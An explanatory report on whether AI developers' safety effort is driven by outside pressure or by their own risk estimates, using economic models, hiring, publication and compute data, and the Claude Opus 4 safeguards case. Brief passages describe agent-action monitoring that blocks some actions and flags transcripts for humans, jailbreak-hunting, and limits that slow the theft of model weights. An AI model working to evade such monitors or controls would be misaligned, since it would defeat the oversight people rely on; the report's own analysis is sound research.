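# Does AI Developers' Safety Effort Follow Outside Pressure or Their Own Estimates of Risk?

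## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer's safety effort is the staff, money and computing power it devotes to making its systems less harmful, along with the actions it takes for that purpose. These actions include studying how models fail, testing new models for dangerous abilities, making commitments to governments and sometimes delaying a release.

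There are two main explanations for why developers increase their safety effort. The first is external pressure, meaning anything outside the developer that makes neglecting safety more damaging to it, such as hearings, laws, lawsuits, press reports and customers' demands. The second is the developer's internal risk estimate, meaning its own judgement, usually based on tests, of how likely and how severe harm from its system is. Which explanation is right matters for policy. If effort follows pressure, dangers that nobody outside the company has noticed will get little attention. If it follows risk estimates, much depends on the quality of the developers' tests and on whether the results reach people who can stop a release.

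### What each explanation predicts

Effort is risk-driven when it begins because a developer's internal risk estimate rose, before harm or outside pressure. If the risk explanation is right, effort should rise after a capability jump, a marked rise in what a developer's newest model can do, whether or not the public has seen it. Developers usually know of a jump before anyone else does. Several have also published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

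If outside pressure drives safety effort, effort should rise after events that outsiders can see and change little after a jump in capability that only the company knows about. Many of these visible events start with an incident, in which a system causes harm or breaks a safety limit. Effort that begins after an incident or outside pressure is reactive.

The two explanations also predict different kinds of effort. Legislators, journalists and customers can reward only what they can observe, so pressure should mostly produce visible effort, such as pledges, published policies, new committees and well-known hires. A developer worried by its own test results also has reason to take steps that outsiders never see, such as tightening security around a model, giving safety experiments more computing power or quietly postponing a release. These are only tendencies, because an inspector with legal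 powers can demand hidden work, and a worried developer may publish its safety research so that competitors will use it.

Reactive effort should fade as attention moves elsewhere, unless the pressure has produced a law that stays in force. Drug makers, for example, tend to become less careful as time passes after a serious error. Risk-driven effort should last as long as the danger does, though it may shrink for good reason, for instance if a safeguard comes to need fewer resources or better tests show that the original worry was exaggerated.

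*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, suggests another way to tell the two explanations apart. It argues that firms look for alternatives when results fall below an aspiration level, the lowest result managers will accept, rather than constantly looking for the most profitable course, as economists assumed. The search stays close to the symptom of the problem and to what the firm already does. For an AI developer the problem could be a hostile hearing or an alarming test result, so the theory does not favour either explanation. It does imply that safety effort should come in bursts and that its subject should match its trigger. For example, a scandal over a chatbot's advice to teenagers should lead to age checks, and a test showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen should lead to biological safeguards. If the age checks arrive after the biological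 finding, the finding probably did not cause them.

### A model of the developer's choice

The level of effort, taken alone, cannot show which explanation is right. A small model makes the reason clear.

Let a developer choose an amount of effort e, at a cost of c per unit. With no effort at all, it puts the chance of serious harm at r. Each unit of effort removes a constant proportion of the remaining chance, at a rate k, which leaves a chance of r·exp(−k·e). Harm would cost the developer B, made up as follows:

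B = D + q·F

D is the developer's own loss, which it would suffer even if no outsider reacted: damaged systems, interrupted work, and whatever weight its leaders give to having hurt people. F is the penalty that outsiders could impose, and q is the chance that they hold the developer to account. The developer picks e to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

c·e + r·exp(−k·e)·B

A little more effort costs c per unit and saves k·r·B·exp(−k·e) per unit. The saving shrinks as effort grows, so the developer keeps adding effort until the two are equal. Solving c = k·r·B·exp(−k·e) for e gives

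e* = (1/k)·ln(k·r·B/c)

If k·r·B is no larger than c, even the first unit of effort costs at least as much as it saves, so the best choice is zero effort.

If k = 1, r = 0.1, B = 100 and c = 1, then e* is ln 10, or 2.3. If new tests persuade the developer that its system is twice as dangerous, r becomes 0.2 and effort rises to ln 20, or 3.0. Greater outside pressure can produce the same rise while r stays at 0.1. The original B of 100 could consist of an own loss of 20 and a penalty of 400 with a 20% chance of being imposed. If a law on reporting incidents raises that chance to 45%, B becomes 200 and effort again rises to 3.0. Because r and B enter the formula only as a product, an observer who sees effort go from 2.3 to 3.0 cannot tell which of the two changed.

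The remaining danger, meaning the chance of harm at the developer's chosen level of effort, does differ. It is c/(k·B), which is 1% in the starting case. When r doubles, the extra effort only brings the danger back to 1%, but when B doubles, the danger falls to 0.5%. This difference would be a good test if outsiders could measure the remaining danger, but often the only figure available is the developer's own estimate.

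Because r and B multiply, neither force has an effect when the other is close to zero. Effort drops to zero if r falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while B stays at 100, or if B falls from 100 to 10 while r stays at 0.1. A developer convinced that its system is harmless will ignore a moderate threat of punishment, and a developer that sees the danger but expects to suffer little from it will ignore the danger. Asking which force triggers effort therefore means asking which one changed when both were already present to some degree.

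The model's basic structure comes from the economics of accident law. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) traced that field to mainly informal work by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi (1970) and Richard Posner (1972), followed by formal results from Brown (1973). In the basic version, a party spends x on care, causes harm h with probability p(x), and minimises x + p(x)h. A party that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose the level of care that is best for society.

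In practice, parties that cause harm often avoid paying for it, so Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, replaced h with q·min{h, y}, where q is the chance of a lawsuit and y is everything the party owns. Care falls short when victims may not sue or when the harm exceeds the party's assets. Shavell expected lawsuits to be unlikely where harm is hard to trace or spread over many people, as with health and environmental risks. AI seems to have the same problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found little evidence that the major AI developers could not pay for the harm they might cause, but judged that courts would struggle to establish who caused harms arising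 from many interacting AI agents. For such harms, the weak point in B is q, the chance of being held to account, more than the size of the penalty.

The cost of effort, c, can also change. For an AI developer, it includes sales lost while a model waits for further testing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that such delays may hand market share to less cautious competitors. If c doubles from 1 to 2 in the example, effort falls from 2.3 to 1.6, even though the developer's view of the danger and the threat of punishment are unchanged. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explained underinvestment in safety by this pressure to be first. They allowed that the advantage of being first may be weak, in which case caution costs less. They also assumed, as a worst case, that AI companies care only about profit, though they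 thought this implausible. In the model above, motives other than profit belong in D.

A higher risk estimate does not always call for more spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, studied how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data. Under some plausible assumptions, the best amount first rises with the data's vulnerability and then falls, because extremely vulnerable data may cost too much to protect. Something similar can happen here if the systems that look most dangerous are also the hardest to make safe. If r doubles to 0.2 while k falls from 1 to 0.05, k·r·B falls to 1 and the best level of effort is zero. A developer that does nothing after an alarming test may therefore have ignored the result, or it may have concluded that none of its safeguards work. In the second case, the sensible response is to withhold the system, an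 option the formula leaves out. Gordon and Loeb also found, for two broad classes of cases, that a firm should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss. The same ceiling holds in the model above, where the developer in the starting case spends 2.3 to guard against an expected loss of 10.

Economists have begun to apply this kind of reasoning to the AI industry directly. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Each firm aims for a total amount of safety training equal to

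(β·b·A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the penalty for insufficient safety training, A is the sensitivity of the firm's profit to its costs, λ is the price of safety data, and β describes how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 1, doubling the penalty raises the target by 41%. When the supplier's own training already reaches the target, the firms add nothing. The penalty b reflects both how often accidents happen and how much each one costs, so the level of investment doesn't distinguish risk from pressure any better than it does in the simpler model.

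In Tsoy's main version, the firms bear the whole cost of accidents. The supplier still invests in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model, but it keeps only part of the gain and may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Pressure on customers can thus reach an AI developer through prices, even if nobody names the developer in a hearing or lawsuit. If a regulator merely moves existing liability from the firms to the supplier, safety investment stays the same and the supplier's fee goes up. Tsoy's model covers lesser failures, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses, so we can learn little from either model about the gravest dangers developers test for.

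### Using dates instead of levels

Changes in safety effort, capability jumps and scandals can all be dated. The following invented series gives the number of safety staff a developer hired in each of ten quarters.

| Quarter | Safety hires | Event in that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | |
| 2 | 10 | |
| 3 | 10 | Capability jump |
| 4 | 10 | Scandal |
| 5 | 18 | |
| 6 | 12 | |
| 7 | 10 | Scandal |
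| 8 | 17 | |
| 9 | 12 | Capability jump |
| 10 | 10 | |

The rise in quarter 5 fits both explanations, since it came one quarter after a scandal and two quarters after a capability jump. Quarter 8 favours pressure, because hiring jumped to 17 directly after the second scandal, five quarters after the last capability jump. Quarter 10 also favours pressure, because hiring fell back to its usual level when there had just been a capability jump but no scandal.

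Quarter 8 is the stronger of the two pieces of evidence. The rise in quarter 5 could be a delayed response to the capability jump in quarter 3, but only if the developer takes two quarters to respond to a jump. In that case, the response to the jump in quarter 9 would not appear until quarter 11. The developer hired within one quarter of the second scandal, which counts against such a long delay. But testing a new model and agreeing on what the results mean may take longer than learning of a scandal.

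The hiring series is limited evidence of how long effort lasts. A developer needs only one burst of extra hiring to enlarge its safety team permanently, so the return to 10 hires after each burst doesn't necessarily mean that interest faded. If the eight additional people hired in quarter 5 and the two in quarter 6 all stayed, effort rose and remained higher. To tell whether it did, a researcher needs data on headcount, departures and spending as well as new hires.

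A researcher would normally study such a series with an event study, which compares what an organisation did just before and just after a dated event, ideally against others that did not face it. Suppose a second developer had no scandal in quarter 7 but still went from 10 safety hires to 13 in quarter 8, perhaps because investors had put new money into the whole industry. The first developer's hiring rose by seven, so subtracting the second developer's increase of three leaves four hires that the scandal may have caused. This assumes that the scandal did not affect the second developer. If its managers hired the three extra people as a precaution after reading about their competitor's trouble, the true effect is larger than four.

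A further test is to compare developers with one another. In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each party is and must set a single standard for all of them. If that standard alone determines care, the more dangerous parties take no more care than the less dangerous ones. Under liability, each party considers the damages it might have to pay, given what it knows of its own risk, so the more dangerous parties generally take more care. If developers under the same law differ widely in their safety effort, and those with the most worrying test results do the most, then their own risk estimates explain part of the difference. That finding would not rule out outside pressure, because liability is a form of pressure that works through the developer's own estimate.

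### What could mislead

Slow hiring can make a developer's safety effort look like a response to the wrong event. A developer may decide in January to double its safety team, advertise in March and have the new staff start in September, two months after a scandal that had nothing to do with the decision. The date when managers approved the budget or posted the vacancies is better evidence than the date when staff started work. Publication dates can also mislead, because a developer can finish a policy and hold it until a convenient moment, such as the week of a summit.

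Anticipation of laws produces the opposite error. Companies follow bills long before legislators vote on them, and a developer that expects a reporting duty next year may hire people now. If a study dates the pressure from the day the law takes effect, this hiring seems to come first and looks risk-driven, when it was really a reaction to the bill becoming likely to pass. Legislators can also copy into law what the leading developers already do. Effort then stays flat, and the law seems to have failed.

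A law may also hide a response to risk. A developer that would choose 2.3 units of effort on its own will make 3 if the law requires 3. If its estimate of the danger then doubles, it would choose 3.0 units on its own, so its effort doesn't change even though it is much more worried. Tsoy also found that a minimum standard has no effect on firms' investment when it is below what they would choose for themselves. Someone who studied only the months around such a law would wrongly conclude that developers do not respond to pressure.

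The hardest problem is that a capability jump can raise both the developer's risk estimate and the outside pressure on it. A more capable model worries its developer. Some weeks later, the model may also do something harmful, which leads to press reports and then a hearing. When a new safety team follows, outsiders credit the hearing, but the developer may have decided to create the team as soon as it read its test results. An incident also makes the two explanations harder to separate because it both embarrasses the developer and gives it new information about risk, so a single event can raise q and r together.

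Researchers can look for cases in which either risk estimates or outside pressure changed without the other. A capability jump in a model that the public never saw should change safety effort only if developers respond to their own risk estimates. If effort changes after a scandal over an old product, or over events unrelated to what the newest models can do, the cause should be pressure. Effort that began after the jump but before the scandal is risk-driven by definition, provided that researchers can date it.

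Even a clear burst of safety effort after a scandal may originate in a risk estimate. Cyert and March observed that managers with a favourite project sometimes wait for a problem that will justify it. Similarly, a safety team whose request for more staff was turned down in spring may get everything it asked for after a bad headline in autumn. The developer is then acting on the team's estimate of the risk, at a time determined by the headline. Someone who looked only at the dates would attribute the whole response to the headline, but a draft of the plan from the spring would show that the team had already proposed it.

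A company's finances also affect how it responds. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve found that airlines with low profits changed their fleets more after accidents than highly profitable airlines did, according to INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*. They attributed this to a stronger concern with survival. Two AI developers might likewise react differently to the same scandal because their finances differ, and anyone who ignored this could wrongly conclude that one takes the risk more seriously than the other.

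Finally, outsiders usually learn of a developer's internal risk estimate only later, from a document the developer wrote, and a company has an obvious interest in presenting a concession to its critics as foresight. The estimate may also be wrong. Shavell extended the 1983 model to cases in which the regulator knows something about the danger that the parties do not, and showed that parties who underestimate the danger take even less care than they would under weak liability alone. A developer with poor tests could follow its own estimates and still do far too little, and its record would look much like that of a developer that did not care.

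## Counting safety staff, research and spending at AI developers

Comparing a developer's safety effort before and after an event requires the same measurement at many dates. AI developers publish few such figures, so outsiders have counted employees, job advertisements and research papers instead. In September 2026, Anthropic released an estimate of the share of its research computing power that goes to safety. Most of these figures cover a single week or month, and the jobs and projects counted as safety work vary from one to another.

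### Staff

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson (2026) gave "a rough estimate" of how many people work on safety at AI companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat described the counting method as undisclosed and pointed out that several different jobs could qualify as safety work, including alignment research (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety (policing what users do with it) and policy.

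The share of a developer's staff who work on safety can vary several-fold depending on which jobs count as safety work. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, of whom 60 do alignment research, 90 police misuse and 150 protect its computers from intruders. The safety share is 2% if only alignment researchers count, 5% if the misuse staff are added and 10% if the security staff are included too. A broad count will also grow with the business, because a company with more users needs more people to police misuse, even if neither outside pressure nor the company's own estimate of risk has changed.

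An average over four companies also hides large differences between them. Mentat put xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at about 200. An unofficial count of the AI safety field in 2025 found only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, compared with 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Its compiler inferred these numbers partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and included only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. When a reader questioned the low figures, the compiler agreed that counting employees who work on safety part of the time could raise them considerably. Another reader objected that such counts miss people who do safety work without calling it that.

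OpenAI may well have enlarged its safety staff between 2025 and 2026, but the difference between 15 and 200 is not evidence of growth, because the two figures use different definitions. Each source also gives only one figure per developer, so neither shows when a team grew.

Even a perfect headcount would not measure the resources staff have. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never given the team the resources it promised. Headcounts have also become harder to compare over time because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now do much of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's own employees, found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. A safety team of 50 people with agents can run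 more experiments than the same 50 could a year earlier. The teams that make models more capable also have agents, so safety's share of the work has not necessarily risen.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements show more precisely than headcounts when a company decided to hire. *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, includes a daily archive of job openings at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on November 25, 2026. Daily records can show whether a company advertised safety jobs in the week before a scandal or the week after.

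Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the companies' career pages in early March 2026 but did not report a separate share for safety. They found that sales and related jobs had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. These figures show why a share can be misleading. If a company kept advertising the same number of safety jobs while it built up a sales force, safety's share of its openings would fall, and the company would seem to be losing interest in safety.

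The number of advertisements is a poor guide to the number of people hired. As Denain and Hutcheson noted, one listing may lead to one hire, ten or none. Some safety listings also stay up for years. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a small job-tracking site, showed 749 openings at OpenAI on August 21, 2026. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years, and one for an alignment researcher had been open for two. FirstIn suggested that such jobs have very high requirements or unattractive pay, or that candidates keep refusing them. OpenAI may also be keeping the listings open so that it can hire from them repeatedly. In that case it could double its hiring of alignment researchers without posting a new advertisement, and an event study based on new listings would miss the increase.

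Counts of job openings also depend on how roles are classified. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article, used an AI coding tool to sort openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It grouped AI safety with trust and safety and ordinary security engineering, but placed alignment and interpretability under research. By this count, Anthropic had the most safety openings. Two people working from the same career page can apparently even disagree about whether a safety team is hiring. The article described OpenAI's alignment team as not publicly hiring. But it refers to events of 2025, and by FirstIn's dates OpenAI had been advertising for an alignment researcher since about August 2024. Either the sorting missed that listing or the listing was not continuously visible.

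Job advertisements are more useful for showing what the work is about. Axios' *Help wanted* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI was looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, and that Anthropic was advertising for safety analysts. Axios linked the hiring to the growing power of the models. OpenAI's advertisement is consistent with a worry about biological misuse, but it doesn't show whether that worry began with a test result or a legislator's question.

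### Published research

Publand research records go back further than any of the staff counts. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities (making models more able) or something else, then rounded the safety probability to yes or no.

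Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 simplifies the analysis but discards information. If the language model gives each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, the best guess is that four of them are, but rounding gives a count of zero. Titles can also leave out safety work, since a paper on training methods may include months of safety testing that its title doesn't mention.

For each developer, Finke fitted a curve made of straight segments to the yes-or-no answers, to estimate the probability that a publication at a given date is about safety. The estimated share of safety publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke considered the rise at OpenAI rational for a company whose models were becoming more powerful, which is the risk explanation. Finke was most surprised by Anthropic's fall and concluded that the company owed its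 reputation for safety mostly to its work around 2023.

Neither conclusion is secure, because safety's share of posts can fall while the amount of safety research stays the same. If Anthropic published ten safety posts every year while its other posts grew from five to twenty, the safety share would drop from 67% to 33%. Finke also suggested that product teams, such as the one behind the programming tool Claude Code, might simply have become more vocal.

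A reader of the version that Finke posted to a discussion forum, also titled *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate website for alignment research, which the study had not searched. Finke agreed and said that a second version would have to include them. The omission lowers Anthropic's share. It could also have created part of the downward trend, if Anthropic published more of its safety posts only on the separate site over time.

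Another reader objected that developers rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. The important figure is the share of work on the most advanced language models that concerns safety, and the reader thought it could not be determined from public sources. Finke had expected developers to publish at least the successful results after about six months, but the reader replied that they rarely do.

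Secrecy of this kind can raise the safety share by itself. Suppose a developer completes 20 safety papers and 80 capabilities papers a year and publishes them all, so that safety makes up 20% of the total. If it then keeps half of the capabilities papers secret, the share rises to 33% with no additional safety work. OpenAI's apparent improvement could have come about this way, and the titles alone aren't enough to rule that out.

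Google DeepMind's numbers have the opposite bias. It does much scientific research unrelated to its main language models and can publish that work freely, so its safety share looks low compared with those of companies that do little science. Finke also warned against comparing the companies directly because DeepMind's figures come from an index of papers and the other two companies' figures come from blogs. The margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly do. The study therefore gives no firm ranking of the three developers, and the trends within each company depend on publishing habits that changed during the same years.

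### Computing power and money

Outsiders normally can't see how a developer divides its computing power, so giving more to safety research would suggest that the developer itself is worried. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that developers report how they allocate theirs, along with how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

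That figure leaves out the computing power that Anthropic uses to answer customers, and it covers a single week, in which one large training run could have lowered the safety share. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported that Anthropic also cautioned that the share does not directly represent its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. For instance, reading a model's answers to find where its reasoning went wrong takes many hours of skilled work but little computing power.

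Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of it had gone to research and the July week was typical, safety's 6% share of research computing would have cost roughly $600 million that quarter. The true figure must be lower because customers use much of the capacity. If research took only a tenth of the spending, safety computing would have cost roughly $60 million.

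Salaries look small by comparison. If all 373 people in Olson's count earned $445,000, the top of the range in OpenAI's advertisement, their combined base pay would be $166 million a year, or about $41 million a quarter. Share awards could raise the cost considerably. Still, one developer's safety computing may cost more than the base pay of the safety staff at all four developers, so a study that relied on headcounts would miss changes in most of that spending.

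The share and the amount can also move in different directions. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer could halve safety's share and still spend twice as much on it as the year before. The model in the previous section depends on the amount, since safeguards work through the effort a developer actually makes. The share is better evidence of priorities, because it shows how the company chose to use its new resources.

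Anthropic also reported how it monitors its agents. In August 2026 an automatic system checked more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system reviewed finished work, marked about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passed the 50 or so most urgent to people. The oversight operation is large but uses little human labour. Its figures would be hard to use as a measure of effort, because a rise in blocked actions could mean that Anthropic had tightened its monitoring or that its agents had begun to misbehave more often.

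Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public offered another possible source, because public companies have to disclose their finances. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Under this legal form, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty gives directors a reason to spend on safety but doesn't set an amount.

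In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) drew ten main points from the filing, none of which gives a figure for safety spending. He reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. Anthropic could therefore pay for many more safety researchers. If it holds back, likelier reasons than a lack of money are a shortage of suitable people, a belief that more effort would achieve little, or the lead that competitors would gain while it diverted chips and time.

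Anthropic has been fairly explicit about this last reason. It expected its reported measurements to change if developers agreed to slow frontier AI together, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged. Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others did, but would not slow down alone. An agreement among developers would make safety effort easier, so Anthropic could then do more of it without a new scandal or a new finding about its models.

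Mowshowitz also thought that the filing played down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The audience may explain this, since investors may dislike hearing that a company will sacrifice revenue, while legislators and the public want reassurance that it will. Anthropic therefore has reason to sound less devoted to safety in a securities filing than in a document like its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses progress towards the goals in its charter and begins with the technical problems of AI safety. The company intends to publish that report every year. Repeating the same figures in each report would help to show long-run changes, but annual figures can't separate the effect of a model's test results from the effect of a scandal a few weeks later.

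### Setting the figures against events

Neither Finke nor Denain and Hutcheson compared safety effort just before and just after a dated event. Finke's data cover the longest period but contain too few publications for such a comparison.

| Developer | Publications | Years | Average per year | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 | 2016–2025 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | 86 | 2021–2025 | 17 | 4 |
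| Google DeepMind | 233 | 2023–2025 | 78 | 19 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. At its average rate, OpenAI would have published about three posts in those six months, so one more or one fewer on safety would change the share of safety posts by a third. A post published after the hearing could also describe research that began before GPT-4's release. Google DeepMind published far more, but its index starts after ChatGPT's release, so there is no earlier period for comparison.

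Even 19 papers a quarter are too few to detect a fairly strong response. Suppose a tenth of DeepMind's papers normally concern safety, or about two a quarter, and a scandal doubles that to four. Chance alone would produce four or more safety papers in about one quarter in nine. A researcher who looked at several events would probably find such a chance increase after one of them. Finke's curve also treats the safety share as changing continuously, so it would turn a sudden jump after a hearing into a gradual slope that seemed to begin before the hearing.

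The long-term trends do not favour either explanation. Between 2016 and 2025 OpenAI's models became far more capable and public attention to the company grew enormously, so either outside pressure or its own estimates of risk could explain its rising share of safety research. Neither easily explains Anthropic's falling share, since its models also became more capable and its public profile grew. Changes in what the companies chose to publish could account for both trends.

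Job advertisements are more likely to allow a real test. With daily records, a researcher could compare the number of new safety listings in the weeks before and after an event, then subtract any change in listings for other technical jobs to remove the effect of general growth. If the event involved only OpenAI, the researcher could also compare it with Anthropic. The researcher would have to define a safety job before looking at the dates, and treat listings that stay open for years separately. The test would still show only when the companies tried to hire, so it would miss any response that consisted of moving existing staff to safety work.

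Regular figures on the share of computing power used for safety could reflect a developer's decisions sooner than staff counts, because a company can reassign chips much faster than it can hire. A rise in the share might follow its cause by days. Anthropic's figure covers only one week in July, so it gives a starting value but no trend. If Anthropic and its competitors reported the share every week, researchers could check whether it rose when a new model produced worrying test results or only when the press found out. But publishing the share would give developers a reason to classify more of their ordinary research as safety, because legislators and customers could reward a higher figure.

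## How developers' own risk estimates set off safety work

When a developer follows a frontier safety framework, its test results and the safeguards it adds afterwards are usually dated. Outsiders can therefore look for other events between the test and the safeguard that might explain why the developer added it. This makes the frameworks better evidence than staff or paper counts of whether risk estimates drive safety work.

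### From a test result to a safeguard

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. The most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

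A developer begins with a threat model, which describes how an AI system could lead to severe harm, and works out what capabilities the system would need for that to happen. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. A model reaches Anthropic's comparable threshold, CBRN-3, if it can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

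Developers can't let a novice try to build a weapon, so they test for these abilities indirectly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic studied how much the model helped novices, checked whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and tested it on a published set of biology questions. A careless test can miss abilities that a determined user would find, so in seven of the twelve policies, developers stated that they intended to draw out everything a model can do.

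Someone must then decide what the results mean. Suppose novices complete 25% of the steps in a harmless substitute task without the model and 40% with it. Neither definition gives a number for deciding whether this is "meaningful" or "significant" help. It may also be hard to tell who makes that decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that it was unclear who had the final say or a veto over major steps such as pausing development, and that seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

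When results are ambiguous, the burden of proof determines whether a developer must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. If the policy had required proof that a model had reached the threshold, an ambiguous result would not have triggered stronger safeguards.

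Acting on ambiguous results can make sense. Suppose safeguards cost 5 and would prevent an expected loss of 50 if the model is over the threshold, but are useless otherwise. They are worth having whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 5/50, or 10%. A developer that waited until it was 90% sure would often go without safeguards worth having.

The main safeguards either limit what users can get from the model or protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run it without restrictions. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical, as OpenAI rated the cyber abilities of its Astra models in 2026, also needs them during development. If a developer cannot make its safeguards good enough, it is supposed to stop. Nine of the twelve policies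 gave conditions for halting a release, and eight did so for halting development.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

The clearest case of this process is the launch of Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision to apply them back to the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to go without the new protections, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. After its launch, Anthropic decided to protect its next frontier model more strongly, even if tests had not shown a need. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to learn from using them.

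Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the substitute tasks, including tasks on acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

The new protections included classifiers, which are smaller AI models. They read users' requests and the main model's answers as they appear, and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable requests. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The company also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past all the safeguards, and hired firms to watch for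 them on public forums and black markets. Vetted customers with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

For the weights, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access. Another control limits how fast data can leave the secure computers. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and outgoing traffic cannot exceed ten megabytes a second, a thief needs about 28 hours to copy them, during which the company may notice. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

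The classifiers added what Anthropic called a moderate amount of computing to each request and sometimes blocked harmless questions. The company kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Public events don't explain the timing well, since Anthropic had already acknowledged in February, when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that models in the near future might need the stronger protections. The new safeguards also covered the same subject as the worrying tests. Stronger evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic launched on the same day as Opus 4. Its gains in the tests were more modest and did not approach the threshold, so Anthropic left it under the older protections. The test results can explain why only Opus 4 received the new safeguards, but outside pressure can't easily do so, because journalists,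 legislators and customers were watching the same company launch both models. Cost could also be part of the reason, since classifiers add proportionally more to the price of a cheaper model.

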